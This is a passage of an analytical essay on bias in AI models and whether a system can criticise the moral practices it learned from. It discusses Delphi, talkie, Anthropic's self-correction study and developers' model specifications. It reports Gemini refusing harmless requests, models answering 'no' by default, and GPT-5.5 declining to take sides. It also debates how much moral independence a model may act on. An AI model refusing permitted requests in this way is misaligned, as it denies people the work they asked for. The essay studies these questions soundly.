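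The operation closely resembles the one that Gonen and Goldberg found shallow, so the models might still infer a candidate's race from other features. Karvonen and Marks tested one such feature by removing the names and adding membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Morehouse or at a mostly white university such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the correction greatly reduced this gap too, although they had built it from a separate set of texts that did not involve these colleges. This is encouraging, but they measured only interview decisions, and information about race may well remain elsewhere in the activations and affect other tasks.

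Even a perfect correction of this kind would guarantee only that the same CV gets the same answer. Audits that use identical CVs cannot measure what happens when past exclusion has left one group with weaker CVs, because they remove that difference.

### Correction without regard to context

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from drawing people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Users had asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and of America's founding fathers, and some of the pictures showed Black and Asian people in those roles. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained in a blog post that the developers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

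The tuning had a reasonable purpose. A model that closely follows its training images may draw a white man nearly every time someone asks for a picture of a doctor, even though the request doesn't specify race or sex, and adding variety corrects that. But the request for soldiers of 1943 was about a particular army, and the historical record of what it looked like was accurate. Changing the soldiers' faces made a racist regime's army look inclusive, which also misrepresented the regime's injustice. Whether the same adjustment corrects a stereotype or falsifies history depends on the context of the request.

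Bolzoni and Capraro found similarly uneven behaviour in newer text models. They asked each model how far it agreed, from 1 to 7, that it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 7 for torturing a woman, torturing a man and abusing a man, but 1.48 for abusing a woman. No obvious moral principle would allow torturing a woman for this purpose but not abusing her. In earlier work, Capraro attributed similar results to post-training, which may have taught models to react to the phrase "abuse a woman" because public debate has made it prominent. This explanation remains a conjecture, and other developers' models behaved differently. GPT-5.5 strongly opposed both abusing and torturing a woman but tended to accept doing either to a man. DeepSeek V4-Flash fully accepted all four acts, and Llama 4 Scout rejected them all.

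## Whether a system can criticise the practices it learned from

Most of the corrections described so far came from people, such as the lecturer at St George's and the developers who post-train language models. But a language model can write an argument against a law or a hiring rule, so it might be able to criticise a practice that nearly everyone who wrote its training text accepted.

### The sceptical argument

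A sceptic can argue that this is impossible:

1. A learner's standards come only from its data.
2. The data record what people approved, not what is right.
3. So a learner cannot judge that what those people approved was wrong.

The first premise is too simple, because a learner also relies on the algorithmic assumptions that Johnson describes and on the standards that developers choose for post-training. The sceptic can amend the premise to say that a learner's standards come from its data and its developers. Since the developers usually belong to much the same society as the people in the data, the amended premise supports the sceptic's conclusion nearly as well.

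Whether the second premise is true depends on the system. The selectors' past decisions at St George's showed whom they had invited, but not why, or what the rejected applicants thought of the decisions. A program that fits those decisions has no basis for criticising them. A large library, by contrast, may hold the laws of a slave state, escaped slaves' accounts of living under them, and sermons for and against slavery. But the texts are not labelled as right or wrong, and counting how many take each side would not show which are right.

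Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because people can use a standard they learned from a source to criticise part of that source. Suppose a girl studies 1,000 of a shopkeeper's old bills. The totals are correct in 950 of them, but in the other 50, all for customers from one village, the shopkeeper added a tenth to the total. If she learns addition from the bills, she will see that 50 are wrong, even though she learned only from his bills. But if she learns only to predict his totals as closely as possible, she will add a tenth for that village too.

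Ordinary training pushes a system towards the second result, since copying the overcharge reduces its error. The sceptical argument is therefore wrong about what is possible, but it describes fairly well what happens when developers reward a system only for matching past verdicts. The sceptic can also point out that the girl can check her addition independently of the shopkeeper's bills by counting the coins herself. The equivalent check in morality is less obvious.

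### Railton on learning to criticise

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton argues that there is something like an equivalent, and that a machine could learn it. Average moral opinion has changed a lot in the past 200 or 300 years. Most people think that it has improved in some ways and could still improve in others, which would make no sense if morality were simply average opinion. So, in Railton's view, developers cannot make a system ethical by sampling opinions.

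Developers could instead help a system learn how people criticise opinions. People ask whether a judgment gives equal weight to everyone it affects and whether it treats similar cases alike. They also ask whether an arrangement benefits all who take part in it, and whether it uses someone merely as a means. Railton notes that utilitarians, Kantians and others who disagree about the foundations of ethics accept many of these tests. He compares this to science, where nobody can prove that knowledge is possible without assuming something first, but people's ways of criticising evidence have produced working technology. He thinks anyone who demands a proof before trusting any moral criticism should demand the same of science.

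His main evidence that such practices can be learned comes from children. If a substitute teacher tells three- or four-year-olds to raise their hands before speaking, they do it. If the teacher tells them to jab the child beside them with a pencil when they want to speak, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child. Nobody rewards them for refusing, and a teacher may even send them out of the room. Railton concludes that children distinguish moral from conventional authority, largely without explicit teaching. He adds that infants already keep track of which adults help other people, not just the infants themselves, and use this to decide whom to learn from.

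The example shows that a young learner can reject an order from someone whose other orders they accept. But most of these children live among people who disapprove of jabbing, so they may be applying a common norm to a teacher who departs from it. Criticising a norm that everyone around them accepts would be harder. For example, a child in a slave-owning household might refuse to jab a classmate but see nothing wrong with an adult beating a slave.

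Railton hopes that AI will eventually help correct people's moral views, as it may correct their views in medicine or cosmology. Because any one moral theory may be mistaken, he also wants developers to build systems that keep to the judgments that well-supported theories share. Such a system could still go beyond received opinion, because theories can agree with one another and disagree with the public. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both have condemned slavery in a town where most people approved of it. But the system would have little to add on questions where the theories conflict.

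Railton did not claim to know how far a machine could get. In his later *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics* (Railton, 2022), he observed that nobody has an "ethical algorithm" to program into a machine. He asked whether the learning methods that had succeeded with games and language might also succeed with morality, and what conditions would make that more likely.

### What such a learner might still lack

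In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of a book to which Railton contributed, Symons argues that the conditions under which a system learns matter more than Railton allows. Developers make a moral decision when they choose whether to let a system learn from a racist web forum. Symons writes that machine learning tends towards consensus, whereas mature moral sensitivity requires a capacity to criticise. Moral learning for AI therefore needs teachers who are critical of their own community's norms.

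Symons describes Railton's background idea as conformity to the judgments and practices of a moral community. This seems unfair, because the children Railton describes in the interview refuse to conform. But the point about teachers still holds, because somebody has to decide which lessons a system should take from a mixed record. It also raises the question of where the critical teachers learned to be critical. If they learned it from the same flawed community, such a community can produce critics, and Symons has no general reason to say that a machine could not become one. If they needed critical teachers of their own, the same question arises about those teachers, and so on without end.

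In a passage that Symons quotes from another chapter of the book, Shannon Vallor and Wendell Wallach object to deriving a machine's values from how people behave. Observation may reveal what a person or a community prefers, they write, but "it will not indicate what is right, good, just, or appropriate". They are plainly correct that behaviour alone cannot show this. Recordings of every job interview in a country for a year would show which applicants employers preferred, but no analysis of them would prove the preference just.

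Railton can accept this, since he also denies that ethics is a summary of preferences. He wants a machine to learn how people argue about their preferences. A critic could answer that arguments are behaviour too, so a machine that observes them learns only which arguments people find persuasive. That is true, but it is equally true of students learning logic. They observe teachers accepting some inferences and rejecting others, and many learn to catch the teacher's mistakes. Vallor and Wallach's objection shows that a description of behaviour does not justify a moral conclusion, but not that someone who learned to reason from such behaviour will reason badly.

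Another worry concerns the system making the criticism. In *Autonomised harming*, a paper on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Eggert (2023) starts from the point that artificial agents lack the rights and duties that our rules about permissible harm rely on. One could go further and say that machines lack moral receptiveness, meaning that injustice gives them no reason to act, even when they produce a sentence condemning it.

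If so, we might have good grounds for refusing to let a machine decide, and it would make no sense to blame one for deciding badly. But a criticism can be sound even if its source has no duties. A calculator cannot care about the overcharged villagers, but it can still show that their bills are wrong. The worry is stronger if a critic needs to be receptive to notice what matters. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme, Eggert describes moral reasoning as starting from a concrete problem and working out whose rights are at stake and what people might have to sacrifice, rather than applying one theory to everything. A system that cared about nothing might overlook some of this. We can partly test whether it does by giving it cases and checking what it leaves out.

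### Using one part of the record against another

The most defensible position is between Railton's and the sceptic's. A large body of text contains general principles and dissent as well as prejudice, so a system can use one part to criticise another. But something other than the text itself has to determine which part prevails.

In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used the American Declaration of Independence's principle that all men are created equal to condemn the United States for allowing slavery. Five years later, in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the Supreme Court argued that the founders could not have meant the Declaration to include Black people, because they had tolerated slavery. Both arguments remove the contradiction between the Declaration and slavery, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer Douglass's.

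A simpler example shows how a machine could make the choice. Suppose a system learns from old books that make three claims. Any two of them could be true together, but not all three, so the system has to drop one. The figures in this example are invented.

| Claim | Books that assert it | Other accepted judgments that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Every competent adult should have a vote | 400 | 12 |
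| Women are competent adults | 300 | 9 |
| Women should not have a vote | 600 | 1 |

The same books can lead the system to different conclusions, depending on its rule for weighing claims. If it drops the claim that the fewest books assert, it will conclude that women are not competent adults. Its beliefs will then be more consistent than those of many of the books' authors, but worse. If it drops the claim on which the fewest other judgments depend, it will conclude that women should vote. Pretraining is closer to the first rule because it rewards a model for matching what people wrote most often.

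The second rule is not always better. A society might base dozens of its judgments on the claim that some families are born to rule, and the system would then keep that claim even if it had to reject nearly everything else.

Facts can sometimes settle the matter without a moral rule. The claim about competence is partly factual. If the library also holds examination results in which women did as well as men, a system that weighs evidence properly has good reason to keep that claim. Many prejudices depend on factual claims. But a writer could accept that women were competent and still hold that they belonged at home. Examination results would not refute that view, so the system would need a moral reason to reject it.

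A system that adopts a minority view from its records, such as Douglass's, improves on most of its sources but not all of them. To improve on all of them, it would have to make a criticism that nobody in the records made. People today may have moral blind spots that nobody has noticed. If so, raters won't look for them and bias tests won't cover them, because developers can only test for faults that somebody has thought of.

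### Whether people are any better placed

Like AI systems, people learn their standards from sources that mostly pass on what their society approves, such as parents, books and neighbours. By the sceptical argument's reasoning, nobody who grew up in a slave society could have judged slavery wrong. Some people did, so either the argument is invalid or people have a source of moral knowledge that machines lack.

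Some philosophers, including Peter Singer according to Railton, think that reason alone can establish basic moral principles. If they are right, a machine that reasons well might reach those principles too. Feeling is a more plausible difference between people and machines than reason. Someone who has suffered pain or humiliation has evidence about what it is like, and doesn't need anyone's approval to think it bad. A language model has only second-hand evidence, from what sufferers and witnesses wrote, and that evidence depends on who was able to write and whose writing survived.

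People also meet those they have wronged. A selector may change his mind after working with a doctor he would have rejected, and rejected applicants can complain to him, campaign or go to court. A model may encounter similar objections in conversation, but what it learns from them usually depends on whether its developers train it on those conversations.

Machines also have some advantages over people. A slave-owner who admitted that slavery was wrong stood to lose a fortune, and a selector who admitted to prejudice might have lost his job. A model has no fortune to protect, although the company that trains it may. A model can also compare arguments from many centuries and languages, whereas most people read a few books from their own time and language. Symons observes that most adults can reason, to varying degrees, beyond their group's consensus and their own interests. But in many periods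 most people did not question the worst practices around them, so sceptics should compare machines with those people as well as with Douglass.

### Delphi and moral self-correction

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that produced moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgments, many of which came from paid online workers. Its verdicts were often sensitive to context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save your child okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child wrong. Human raters accepted about 92% of its verdicts on test cases.

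Members of the public soon found worse answers. When someone asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi replied "you should". Presumably it had learned that actions are usually judged more favourably when described with phrases about making people happy, but not which actions such phrases can't excuse. Its developers updated it to block some of these failures.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), arguing that Delphi predicted what a particular group of workers would say but phrased its predictions as verdicts about what is right. The 92% shows only that Delphi agreed with people much like those who supplied its training judgments, just as the figure from St George's showed only that the program agreed with the panel. Delphi therefore fits the sceptical argument well.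 Its developers also chose which judgments to collect and how to instruct the workers, so even this supposedly descriptive system contained some of their own views about morality.

Later models are less like opinion polls. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Deep Ganguli, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models could correct their own bias. With each question, they asked for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, but they did not explain how they would measure bias. This request reduced stereotyped answers in models with about 22 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or more. One test asked about law students who differed only in race. Without a request to avoid discrimination, the largest model favoured white students by about three percentage points. With that request and an instruction to reason first,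 it favoured Black students by about seven.

The models had evidently learned from text what people mean by bias, and could use this to counter other patterns they had learned from the same text. This is direct evidence against the claim that a learner can only repeat its most common lessons. It is weaker evidence of moral judgment, for two reasons. The overcorrection suggests that the model could identify the direction of the correction needed but not its size. And in another test, on which pronoun to use for people in various occupations, the researchers chose which standard the model applied. One instruction made its pronouns largely independent of how many women do each job, and another made them follow the employment figures closely.

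More recent tests have mostly measured how convincing people find models' moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues showed Americans advice on dilemmas from GPT-4o and from the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings cannot show whether a model can criticise moral views that present-day readers accept.

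Consistency is a better test, since a critic has to treat like cases alike. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no". A model might therefore say "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from it. People did not show this pattern. The researchers traced it to post-training, which can apparently add faults to a model's moral judgment as well as remove them. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

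### Models that know only old text

Models like these learned from text in which opposition to slavery had already prevailed. A model trained only on older text comes closer to a direct test of whether a system can criticise the practices it learned from, because people today can see faults in that text that most of its writers did not.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, the largest such model they knew of. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and case law. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked talkie to complete 12 sentences about contested moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can support the household. They sampled 25 completions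 of each sentence and took the more common side as the answer. On ten of the 12 questions, talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides.

Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called both the death penalty for murder and spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable". Many writers of the time held these views, and talkie gave reasons for them much as those writers might have.

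The researchers picked contested questions, so the figure of 10 out of 12 does not measure how far the two models differ on morality in general. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-5.5 is more capable and had very different post-training. In 94 of 300 early samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers had to force it to choose. A fairer comparison would have used the "modern twin" that Talkie's developers also built, which has the same design but was trained on web text.

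On spanking and euthanasia, talkie gave answers on both sides, so it had evidently learned more than one view from its sources. The researchers also compared its usual answers with the oldest available opinion polls, from 1936 to 1969. It agreed with the poll majority on five of eight questions. The three disagreements could have arisen because opinion changed between 1930 and the polls, or because people who published thought differently from people who answered pollsters, so they don't show that talkie judged independently of its sources.

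Yakura and colleagues then let 121 people talk to talkie. Many asked it about the rights of women and racial minorities, and often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but not in its judgments about particular groups. Talkie had both the general principle and the prejudice, which is the situation a learner is in according to the middle position. But the people, not the model, used the principle to criticise the prejudice. The evidence is informal, since it comes from one researcher's reading of the transcripts.

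Even talkie's support for equality may not come entirely from old texts. Its developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its answers during post-training, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this made its behaviour less true to its period. Its training text also contained some later facts, and it knows about the United Nations. This doubt applies less to the moral sentences, because Yakura and colleagues report that the version that completed them had not been trained to follow instructions.

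*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner model, trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Its sample answers came from documents of the period and used only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". The researchers tested its knowledge of events and its understanding of language, but not its morals. Digitised books make up more than 99% of the training data, parliamentary debates 0.4% and records of criminal trials 0.07%. The model therefore learned almost entirely from people who wrote books, and servants and slaves were far more likely to appear in other people's books than to write their own.

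Other models trained on old text also stay close to their sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) tested two small models trained on Polish text published before 1918. Given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", one produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other wrote in the style of a population study but invented its figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews but 82,000 in the whole province. The heading invited such text, and when given a neutral opening, the second model wrote a birth notice. In *TimeCapsule* (2026), a model trained on nineteenth-century text placed the word "progress" near "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while a modern model placed it near "improvement" and "invention". The researchers chose the 50 words they mapped for their connection with empire, so the map shows an association in the old text but not how important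 it was there.

The historians who built Ranke-4B, another family of such models, treat this closeness as a success. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that models trained only on old text reproduce a period's moral judgments more reliably than modern models that role-play. Most of these projects aim to build a model that resembles the past, so they have no reason to encourage it to criticise the past. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that a model's answer may not be "what Victorians thought", because the written record is a biased sample of how people lived and training may flatten the differences within it.

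A model trained on text up to 1930 could condemn slavery by repeating its sources, because Britain had abolished it in most of its empire in the 1830s and the United States in 1865. Slavery would be a hard test only for a model trained on text from a time and place where most writers still defended it. Women's rights are a better subject for talkie, because women in Britain and America could vote by 1930 but many people still opposed their holding high office or working after marriage. Yakura and colleagues asked about both subjects but print no answers on either.

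So far these models have mostly repeated the judgments of the period they learned from, as the sceptic predicts. But talkie is a weak model by current standards. When its developers showed it sample programs in Python, a programming language from decades after 1930, it could write a few one-line programs. In one case it undid a simple cipher by changing addition to subtraction. It had applied the general idea that one operation can reverse another to something none of its sources discussed. A researcher could test for a moral equivalent by showing such a model several arguments that extend a principle to a group its society had excluded, and then asking about a different excluded group. If larger models extended the principle to that group without hints, this would be strong evidence against the sceptical argument.

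### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the company does not want Claude's ethics limited by Anthropic's own mistakes, or by "the flaws and mistakes of Claude's broader time, place, and context". Anthropic hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. In its conduct, however, the constitution asks Claude to keep a very strong default of behaving conventionally. If Claude's reasoning seriously conflicts with values that most people share, such as opposition to murder and exploitation, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong.

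The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are more restrictive. They tell the model not to adopt goals of its own, such as acting as an "enforcer of laws or morality". The model should consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but should not pursue that aim directly unless instructed to. These rules don't stop the model from describing or defending an unpopular moral view when a user asks.

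Both companies therefore separate criticising a practice from acting against it, and Anthropic does more to invite the criticism. Their caution is reasonable because users may be unable to tell a system that has found a real injustice from one that has reasoned its way into an error, and the second could do great harm at scale. Railton sees the opposite danger in a system with no moral independence, which would serve anyone, including people with malicious aims. He admits he has no formula for balancing the two dangers.

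The restriction can also hinder justified criticism. In a society that accepted slavery, a model that treated conflict with widely shared values as a warning sign might have distrusted the argument for abolition. Anthropic's document reduces this risk by naming exploitation among the things that most people oppose, but slave-owners also opposed exploitation and denied that they practised it. A model that may change a practice only by persuasion has to convince people who learned their standards from the same society, some of whom benefit from the practice.
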